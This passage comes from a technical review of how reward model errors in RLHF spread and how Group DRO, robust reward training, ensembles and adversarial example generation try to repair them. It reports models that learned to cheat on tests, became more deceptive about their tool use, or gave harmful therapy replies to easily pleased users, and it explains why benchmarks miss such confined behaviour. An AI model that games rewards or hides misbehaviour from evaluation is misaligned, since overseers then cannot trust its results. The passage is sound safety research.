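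Some of that shift was unrelated to the chosen trait, since models changed in characteristic ways whatever the researchers trained them to do. The direction of the spread was hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts correlated at only about 0.35 with the effects of fine-tuning, and the effects of fine-tuning on the other traits correlated at only 0.42 with those of GRPO. A developer therefore can't rely on a cheap fine-tuning experiment to show where a faulty reward will have side effects in reinforcement learning.

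A reward error can also make a model less honest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an o3-mini model that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) is a counterexample to the simplest version of the explanation. It trained two models on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole that let them pass the test without solving the puzzle. Every training prompt included a sentence hinting at the loophole, and the models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time. Without that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared, even though training had never penalized cheating on prompts that lacked it.

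A strong cue alone can therefore confine a behavior to prompts that contain it. In the toy model, this would happen if c were much easier to change than g. The hint mentioned the test directly and gave the models a reason to cheat that other prompts lacked. A goblin metaphor, by contrast, suits almost any subject. When the reward neither encourages nor penalizes a behavior outside the subdomain, the behavior can spread, but how far it spreads also depends on how closely the model ties it to the cue.

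*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misbehavior spreads more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. The choice of test prompts can also affect whether a behavior appears to spread. Studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents misbehavior from spreading, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the tests, whose results change substantially with prompt length.

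### Testing for confined and spread behavior

A benchmark can miss a confined behavior completely if its prompts don't contain the cue. Even a random sample of real conversations would include few examples. If the therapy policy gave harmful replies to every gameable user and no one else, only 2% of the sampled conversations would show harm. General safety training can make this problem worse, because it improved the therapy policy's benchmark scores without making the policy much safer.

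Testers are more likely to find the bad behavior when they can guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a bad answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave one 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. Guessing wouldn't have worked in the favorite-color experiment, because no tester would think to compare people who like red with people who like blue.

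To look for unexpected cues in the training data, developers could group conversations by user, topic or system prompt and read the highest-rated replies in each group. Clustering methods like those used in medical imaging might find groups that nobody had thought to define. Williams and colleagues point out that outside testers usually can't do this because they don't have the training prompts. In the same study, automated review by a language model detected openly harmful therapy replies but often missed subtler manipulation, such as steering users away from a booking.

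In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI recommends tests that resemble real use and describes building some from failures it had observed. Tests built this way help prevent known failures from recurring, but someone has to notice the failure first. A behavior confined to one subdomain may affect only people who are unlikely to report it. In the therapy experiment, for example, the gameable users gave the harmful replies high ratings.

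When a behavior spreads beyond the subdomain where it was rewarded, it becomes easier to notice but harder to trace. OpenAI saw mentions of goblins becoming more common in November but didn't identify the reward responsible until after GPT-5.4 came out in March. Counting the mentions by personality setting showed where the habit was concentrated, and comparing reward scores for answers with and without them showed which reward favored them. Counting by personality wouldn't have worked on GPT-5.5 alone, because that model had no Nerdy personality where the mentions could be concentrated. Developers who reuse model-written answers therefore need to record which model and training setup produced them.

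Uses of the word "goblin" are also unusually easy to count. A slight increase in overconfidence or flattery could spread in the same way, but investigators would have no word to search for.

Counting a reward's errors doesn't show which ones will spread. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a checker that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a wrong answer shared by all the problems, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single problems. After training, the first repair gave 98.7% accuracy and the second 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The checker's own scores stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the gap.

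## Does training for the worst group repair the reward model or the policy?

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group of comparisons has little influence. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set. Researchers have applied it to reward models, direct preference training and reinforcement learning. It can help with rare prompts when the data contain enough correct labels for them, but it helps much less with rare responses.

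### How Group DRO works

Write θ for a model's parameters and L for its loss. DRO looks for

min over θ of (max over Q of the average of L under Q)

where Q ranges over the chosen set of distributions. If the set is too broad, the model prepares for data that would never occur. Group DRO therefore allows only mixtures of groups that someone has named in advance, such as English and Welsh prompts. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, and the objective becomes

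min over θ of (max over g of L_g(θ))

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it in proportion to

q_g × e^(η × L_g)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts θ to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses. The constant η controls how fast the weights change.

Suppose a crude reward model has one parameter, the number of points it adds to the longer of two answers. English speakers prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs and Welsh speakers in 40%, and 1% of the pairs are in Welsh. Ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry loss gives a bonus of 0.83 points. The table starts from this bonus and equal group weights, with η and the learning rate for the bonus both set to 1.

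| Step | Weight on Welsh | Bonus for length | English loss | Welsh loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| End | 67% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The weights overshoot slightly before they settle. The two losses end up equal, but only because the reward model has stopped using length. It now chooses at random in both languages, so its accuracy rises from 40% to 50% in Welsh and falls from 70% to 50% in English.

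The compromise is this poor because both languages share one parameter. If the reward model could recognize Welsh and had a separate length bonus for it, the losses could fall to 0.61 for English and 0.67 for Welsh. Ordinary training would eventually reach the same losses, because fitting English would not worsen the fit to Welsh. Group weights change the final result only when groups need different values of the same parameters.

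### Why large networks also need regularization

Large networks have so many parameters that groups may not compete during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets with misleading cues in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether two sentences contradict each other, and words like "never" usually accompany a contradiction.

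With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, including those in the rarest group, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and Group DRO had little left to correct. The errors appeared only on new examples. The researchers then added regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

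| Dataset | Training | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
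| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Early stopping without Group DRO greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group in both image tasks, because a network that can't fit everything fits the common cases first. With Group DRO, a strong penalty on large parameters worked about as well as early stopping on images but not on text. Accuracy also fell more from training to test in small groups. In one Waterbirds model, it fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant to be tuned, so that training favors small groups.

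More recent results show how much depends on the cause of the failure. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduced MARLA, a method that needs no group labels. It takes an ordinary classifier and gives extra weight to held-out examples where the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct label. It then finds a few directions in the network's features along which those examples vary most and learns a small correction restricted to them.

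On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, ordinary training reached 88.6% accuracy on average and 41.7% on the worst group. MARLA reached 79.6% and 75.3%. But retraining only the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of each class gave 79.3% and 74.6%, so most of MARLA's worst-group gain on CheXpert probably comes from correcting an imbalance between classes. The results on CelebA are better evidence for the method, because MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% without lowering the average, while balanced retraining reached only 69.6% on the worst group.

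### Robust training of a reward model

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies DRO to reward models without defining any groups. The method covers every distribution within a total variation distance ρ of the training data, where the distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

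For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm finds the reweighting that gives the highest loss within the limit set by ρ. In a batch of ten pairs, each pair starts with a weight of 10%. With ρ = 0.2, the algorithm moves all the weight from the two pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest loss, which then has a weight of 30%. With ρ = 1, that pair gets all the weight.

They trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives averages over five runs.

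| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At the best setting, reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but the weakest category, hard chat, got worse. The average rose by 0.6 points, about one standard error. This is unsurprising, since the method protects against reweightings of its training data and has no information about RewardBench's categories. The results for large ρ also varied a lot between runs. In one run that Mandal and colleagues report in more detail, reasoning scores held up even at ρ = 1, which suggests training had become unstable.

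They then trained policies with a robust version of PPO, which gave more weight to prompts where the policy's response earned little reward after the KL penalty. With ρ = 0.1 throughout, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on one outside test and from 59.9% to 61.6% on another. With ρ = 0.2, the best value for the reward model, both accuracies were slightly lower than with ordinary PPO. On RewardBench, a single run at ρ = 0.1 raised the average from 48.7 to 52.3, but that test measures only whether the policy gives the better of two existing responses a higher probability, not the quality of what the policy writes.

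Groups can also consist of people with unusual preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets in which most users share certain preferences and a minority differ. It first trains a specialist reward model for each group. It then trains one final model to reproduce the score gap that the specialist for the user's group would give for each comparison. The final model gets each user's identifier and past choices, but not their group.

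| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With user information | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| With user information, minority weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Further trained on the minority only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

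On the DSP dataset, the ordinary reward model did worse than chance for the minority, probably because it applied the majority's preferences to them. Giving the reward model information about the user raised minority accuracy by 38 points, and giving the minority extra weight then added only 3. This is expected from the length example, because user information lets the reward model treat the groups differently instead of fitting one compromise to both. Training only on the minority raised their accuracy the most but made the reward model useless for the majority.

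### Groups in direct preference training

DPO uses no separate reward model, so Group DRO can act directly on the policy's loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) minimizes the largest DPO loss of any group. Its method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name. It adds the group's name to each prompt and updates the group weights with the multiplicative rule. It also weights each sampled comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size, so that being sampled less often doesn't put a small group at a disadvantage.

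In simulations with two groups, training for the worst group had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training or weighting by group size alone. Its advantage over weighting by size was smaller when the groups differed only in size. Weighting the groups equally isn't enough when one is also harder to learn.

The researchers also used a variant of DPO with a squared loss to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the most popular answer in a country, and the rejected response was a random other answer. The robust version increased the weight on two countries where the model had done badly from the start, improved accuracy for the worst group, and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. If the plots number the countries in the order listed, those two were Egypt and Japan. Japan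 had more data than any other country, so it would be another example, like worn joints in the X-ray study, of a group that does badly without being the rarest.

This is good evidence that the method can balance preferences that people have expressed. But the policy was choosing between fixed survey options, so the test couldn't reveal a new kind of bad answer. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

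### Groups in the reinforcement learning step

People don't judge the policy's new responses during reinforcement learning, so Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) form groups from the rewards in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They add a small classifier to the critic, the network that predicts future reward in PPO. The classifier divides responses into two groups to maximize the variance between the groups' average returns. The policy then maximizes its average return minus a multiple of that variance, and the two steps alternate.

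During training, reward on the easy group rose quickly but fluctuated, while reward on the hard group rose slowly and steadily. The researchers also multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the probability that it belonged to the easy, high-reward group. This let the policy move further from the reference policy on hard material and discouraged further optimization for reward on easy material.

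The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and compared the method against PPO with a fixed KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers. The remaining comparisons in the table were ties.

| Test | Full method, wins and losses | Without the variance term | Without the adaptive KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4%, 25.9% | 31.1%, 30.1% | 35.2%, 28.5% |
| Helpfulness | 29.5%, 6.7% | 23.4%, 19.5% | 24.6%, 9.2% |
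| Summaries | 34.1%, 17.7% | 29.3%, 24.4% | 31.3%, 22.9% |

Human judges gave similar verdicts on the full method. Both parts seem to help, and the variance term helps more. On harmful requests, however, the full method was about even with DPO, winning 29.6% of comparisons and losing 29.5%. Zheng and colleagues show that the gap in proxy reward between the easy and hard groups narrowed, but they report human and GPT-4 verdicts only for whole test sets. The better average is therefore well supported, but their results don't show whether real quality improved on the hard group.

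*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning tasks where a program can check each answer, so the reward is more trustworthy. The method groups problems by how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and a problem changes groups as the policy improves. One version of the method gives harder groups more weight in the updates. Another keeps the total number of attempts fixed but moves attempts from easy problems to those whose results vary most.

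With either version, the share of math benchmark problems that the policy solved in at least one of eight attempts was about 10% higher than with ordinary GRPO. The gain held for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The weights moved toward problems at the edge of the policy's ability, where it had most to learn. These gains are averages, and they depend on the checker being right. If a checker rejected every correct answer to a problem, that problem would always stay in the hardest group.

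*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies distributionally robust optimization to short spans of text within responses. The method improved most results on unfamiliar math and code tests for two 8-billion-parameter models, but the paper gives no guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

### Missing groups, noisy labels and a lower average

Group DRO protects only the groups specified in training. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a result that holds for at least one group in any division of the data. If training omits that group, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The theorem doesn't imply that this is true of every group.

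In their experiments, incomplete group information was often better than none. They trained Group DRO on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, with information about only one identity at a time, such as Black or Muslim, and measured accuracy across all identities. Worst-group accuracy was between 63% and 67%, compared with 48% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 92% to about 89%. MARLA, which used the known identity only to choose its settings, did about as well as Group DRO. So developers can benefit from imperfect groups, including those found by clustering, but they can't assume that a group they haven't named is safe.

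Noisy labels are a more serious problem for preference data. If people choose the same answer 90% of the time in one group and 60% in another, the lowest possible average losses are 0.33 and 0.67. A reward model that predicted both rates perfectly would still have a higher loss on the second group, and Group DRO would keep adding weight to that group although the model had nothing left to learn from it. The method of Mandal and colleagues has a similar weakness with individual pairs, since the pair with the highest loss in a batch may be mislabeled.

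Small groups add another kind of noise, because a batch may contain only one or two of their examples. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that standard Group DRO made three smaller Llama models worse at labeling messages between patients and doctors. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, fell by an average of 1.9 points for broad categories and 1.6 for narrow ones. The paper's alternative averages each group's loss over time, adds weight only to groups that remain harder than the rest, and limits how much it adds. This method improved on ordinary fine-tuning for all four Llama models. However, averaging can't distinguish a hard group from one whose labels are permanently unreliable.

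Other methods allow for wrong labels directly. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) start from people's ranking of several responses and let a share ρ of its probability move to another ranking. The worst alternative is always the exact reverse of the order that the current scores give, so the loss is

(1 − ρ) × loss for the recorded ranking + ρ × loss for the reversed order of scores

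For a single pair with ρ = 0.1, this loss is lowest when the preferred response scores 2.2 points higher, which corresponds to a 90% chance of being preferred. Ordinary training on one label would push the scores apart without limit. The method roughly preserved performance when labels were clean and helped most when many of the top-ranked responses had wrong labels. It limits the influence of a wrong label, whereas worst-group training can increase it.

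How much average performance falls depends on how strongly the groups conflict. It fell by 0.6 to 2.8 points in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with early stopping, but by 9 points with MARLA on CheXpert. Ramesh and colleagues propose mixing the average loss with the worst-group loss as a compromise. With an equal mix in the length example, the bonus would settle at 0.19 points instead of 0, and the loss would be 0.72 for Welsh and 0.66 for English. The reward model would still choose the longer answer in every pair, so its ranking accuracy would be the same as before the repair.

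### Responses that are not in the data

These objections concern how well DRO handles the comparisons in its training data. Optimizing the policy creates a different problem because it produces responses that nobody has compared, and reweighting can't give more weight to comparisons missing from the data.

Suppose that one answer in 100,000 ends with a list of invented references. A dataset with 20,000 pairs contains 40,000 responses, and there is a 67% chance that none of them has such a list. In that case, robust training of the reward model has no example to upweight. The run in the earlier example, with 800,000 draws, would produce about eight such answers, and the policy can learn from them if the reward model overrates them.

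A larger ρ wouldn't solve this. In the earlier calculation with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, answers with invented references went from 0.1% to 96% of the policy's output, a total variation distance of about 0.96. Mandal and colleagues got their best reward model at ρ = 0.2, and accuracy had collapsed by 0.4. Their distance applies to comparisons rather than single responses, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but optimization can move a policy much further than robust training can cover.

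Newer versions extend the protection but still have this limit. *TPO* (2026) allows for changes in group weights, prompts and preference labels at once, but it keeps the two responses fixed when it allows for wrong labels. Wu and colleagues also tested an online version in which the current policy writes the responses. This adds new responses to the data, and it improved the scores from both the reward model and GPT-4. But a reward model ranks those responses, and if it always ranks answers with invented references first, allowing for a 10% chance of error won't reverse the order.

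DRO can still help with a rare response style if someone suspects the style and the data include some labeled examples of it. Suspecting it takes much the same insight as noticing the chest drains did. Each group in Waterbirds combines a cue with a correct label, and a developer could group comparisons the same way. One group would contain the pairs in which the answer with a reference list won, and another the pairs in which it lost. The second group might be very small, but Group DRO would still make it count in training.

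### When the proxy reward is wrong

Robust training of a reward model uses human judgments, which can reveal a wrong score, but the reinforcement learning step usually has only the proxy reward as a signal. If the reward model overrates bad answers in some group, the policy earns high scores there and the group looks easy. In the therapy simulation, for example, the policy would have appeared to succeed with the users who gave high ratings to harmful advice.

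A constant offset can also mislead a method that compares groups. The earlier reward model scores every Welsh answer 5 points too low, which is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning. The error becomes harmful when the policy is trained to maximize the average of the English and Welsh rewards minus λ times the variance between them. If the English and Welsh answers are equally good and λ = 0.1, an extra point of reward on Welsh prompts counts three times as much as one on English prompts. With λ = 0.2, improving the English answers doesn't raise the objective, and with any larger λ, making them worse raises it.

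The adaptive KL penalty of Zheng and colleagues can help or hurt. If a group scores well because the reward model overrates its answers, the stronger penalty on that group limits the damage. But if a group scores badly because the reward model is unreliable on it, the method loosens the penalty where it should be strong. As with the invented references, halving the penalty coefficient β can turn a minor error into a dominant one.

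Even knowing the groups perfectly wouldn't solve this. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, the ideal policy for the worst group is the same as the ideal policy for the average. Changing the group weights, like changing a prompt's frequency, therefore doesn't change the ideal policy, which keeps any wrong answers that the proxy reward favors.

In a real run with shared parameters and limited time, the group weights affect which prompts the policy learns first. Giving a neglected group more weight helps if its rewards are correct. If they are wrong, the policy trains more on the error, and the extra samples give it more chances to find an overrated answer.

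*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) treats the reward as uncertain, with a range of possible rewards for the responses to each prompt. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same possible reward. Standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) would instead choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward. In practice, the paper's algorithm adds a bonus to GRPO-style training.

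The worst-case and regret criteria can favor different answers. Suppose an ordinary answer is worth exactly 1 point and an unusual one could be worth anything from 0 to 4. The ordinary answer has the better worst case. But choosing it could forgo 3 points, while choosing the unusual answer could lose at most 1, so the regret criterion favors the unusual answer. The regret criterion avoids some of the excessive caution of standard DRO, but it relies on a realistic range. If the unusual answer contains invented references and is really worth −3, using the regret criterion leads to an answer 4 points worse than the ordinary one.

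## What other repairs have been tried, and how well do they work?

Robust training can't give more weight to responses that are missing from the data, so some researchers generate those responses and add them. Others leave the reward model's errors in place and try to keep the policy away from them by lowering doubtful scores or limiting optimization.

### Adding the missing examples

Researchers used this kind of repair on the judge that accepted empty answers, but they discovered the judge's weakness only after a training run had collapsed. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looked for failures before a policy could exploit them. Their method, REFORM, uses a reward model's own scores to generate responses that the model will misjudge.

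REFORM writes bad responses that get high scores by starting from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each step, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens, scores the text so far with each one added, and keeps the token with the highest score after an adjustment meant to keep the text fluent. To write good responses that get low scores, it starts from a well-behaved policy and looks for low-scoring tokens instead. An answer style that ordinary sampling produces once in 100,000 draws may turn up much sooner this way, because every token moves the text toward a scoring error.

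Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for 5% of their training pairs, choosing the pairs with the lowest loss because earlier work had found that these influence training most. They kept a variant if the reward model ranked it incorrectly against the other response in its pair. They added the corrected pairs to the training set, enlarging it by about 10%, and trained a new reward model on all of it.

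In tests, padding responses, capitalizing or misspelling harmful words, and repeating harmful phrases reduced the accuracy of the repaired reward models less, on average, than that of the originals, although capitalization was an exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Those drops are three and nine pairs out of 512, so they could be chance. Policies optimized against the repaired reward model with best-of-16, PPO or DPO wrote about as fluently as those optimized against the original, and a Gemini judge found them slightly less harmful.

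The search clearly beat simpler methods at finding good responses with low scores. But it did only about as well as random edits or prompts based on a list of attributes at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the errors that matter most for optimization. Pathmanathan and Huang used the generated responses without having people label them, so a label is wrong whenever the well-behaved policy writes something bad or the reversed policy writes something good. They acknowledge that generating every possible failure may be intractable and don't claim that the repaired reward model is robust to every paraphrase.

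REFORM finds examples of failure but doesn't explain them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The researchers tested each explanation by editing both responses. If the explanation was "uses more formal language," another model made the lower-scoring response more formal and the higher-scoring one less formal, and the researchers checked whether the scores moved as predicted. They then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed. For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

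The method used 50 response pairs to find six possible biases in a 7-billion-parameter reward model: padding, prestigious language, repeating the user's own details, broadening the topic, decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The researchers then added such features to rejected responses, left the preferred responses unchanged, and fine-tuned reward models on the new pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

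| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

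On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted examples made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, but only for the two older reward models. Scores on a test of general judging ability changed by less than two points.

He and colleagues did not train policies with the repaired reward models, so the effect on a policy is unknown. Their search is also better suited to widespread biases than to local ones. If a bias affects 1% of prompts, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 randomly chosen pairs will come from those prompts.

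### Repairing the reward model's internal features

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes looking for rare-case failures inside the reward model. Liu suggests that a reward model may handle rare inputs with particular groups of neurons, or circuits, which get little training and so become unreliable. Developers would compare neuron activity on common and rare inputs, find groups that become active together on the rare ones, and check whether changing their activity affects the score. They could then generate training examples that activate the weak circuits.

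Nobody has shown that this works. Liu's paper is a position paper without experiments, and the idea that reward models have such circuits is a hypothesis based on research into how language models process rare words. The first step also requires a collection of rare inputs. A developer who already has a set of Welsh prompts could use them to study the reward model's circuits, but the method wouldn't reveal that Welsh was the problem.

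*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested the closest method. It used sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers reversed reward models' correct preferences in several ways, such as paraphrasing both responses, or adding a warning to the better response and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. They then trained a small add-on that reads the features and corrects the score, leaving the reward model unchanged.

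On safety comparisons, the add-on restored the right order in 81% to 100% of the pairs with added sentences, depending on the reward model, but in only 21% to 65% of the paraphrased pairs. A classifier using the same kind of features could recognize at least 92% of the paraphrase cases correctly, so detecting that something is wrong with a comparison is evidently easier than working out the right scores. The researchers trained a separate add-on for each kind of change and tested none of them while training a policy, so a policy might exploit errors that the add-ons don't correct.

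### Distrusting scores when reward models disagree

Developers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and

mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The example below uses five reward models and λ = 0.5.

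| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Invented references, one model objects | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Invented references, no model objects | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When one of the five reward models gives the less careful answer a low score, the minimum and the penalized mean both rank the careful answer higher, but the plain mean does not. If all five models make the same mistake, none of these rules helps.

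Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, neither the minimum nor the penalized mean led to overoptimization, even after the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels. The plain mean did with the reversed labels. With PPO, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and quality suffered.

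Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar responses, but on two of the three tasks, two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining were more likely to make the same errors, so ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. Coste and colleagues' ensemble members had all started from the same pretrained model.

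Reward models that were pretrained differently still shared errors. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, policies learned to write summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models had learned from the same preference data, and a misleading cue in that data can affect all of them.

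An ensemble detects errors through disagreement between its reward models, so it is more likely to catch an error caused by too few examples than one caused by inaccurate labels. Reward models trained on only a handful of Welsh comparisons may score a Welsh answer differently. But if labelers regularly missed wrong deadlines in fluent answers, all the models could score those answers too highly. Disagreement also has to vary between responses to the same prompt, because an equal penalty on every Welsh answer leaves their order unchanged.

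Constant offsets, which are harmless in a single reward model, can undermine the minimum rule. Suppose one of the five models gives every Welsh answer a score 5 points lower than the others do. Its score will nearly always be the lowest, so in Welsh the ensemble amounts to that one model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Even with that penalty, they found that the minimum performed worse than the other rules.

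Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, applied a similar penalty to whole batches of scores from a single reward model to discourage extreme values. The penalty improved accuracy across all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained this way produced answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate.

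Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

−β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

A large β gives nearly the mean, and a very small one gives nearly the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus variance/(2β), but this version can be badly wrong for other distributions. For the disputed answer in the example, with β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.8, while the normal version gives −17, far below any of the five scores. With only five models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%. The paper is theoretical, and its formula helps only if disagreement among the models reflects real uncertainty.

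### Penalizing unusual responses

For best-of-n, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the score. This penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it can lower the score of a rare bad response even if every available reward model overrates it.

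The table shows accuracy with 512 draws. The last column ignores the reward model's score and picks the response with the smallest prediction error.

| Benchmark | Reward score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, although the researchers trained the network only on GSM8K. But on the last two, leaving out the reward score worked even better. The results are good evidence that unusual responses caused much of the damage, but they don't show that the penalty can preserve the benefits of a more useful reward model. The penalty could also lower the score of a correct but unusual solution.

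The penalty would do little about the Welsh question where 30% of the policy's answers give a wrong deadline, since those answers aren't unusual for that prompt.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that making offline training more conservative, to keep a policy close to its reference policy, can increase reward hacking during later online training.

### How much optimization the data can support

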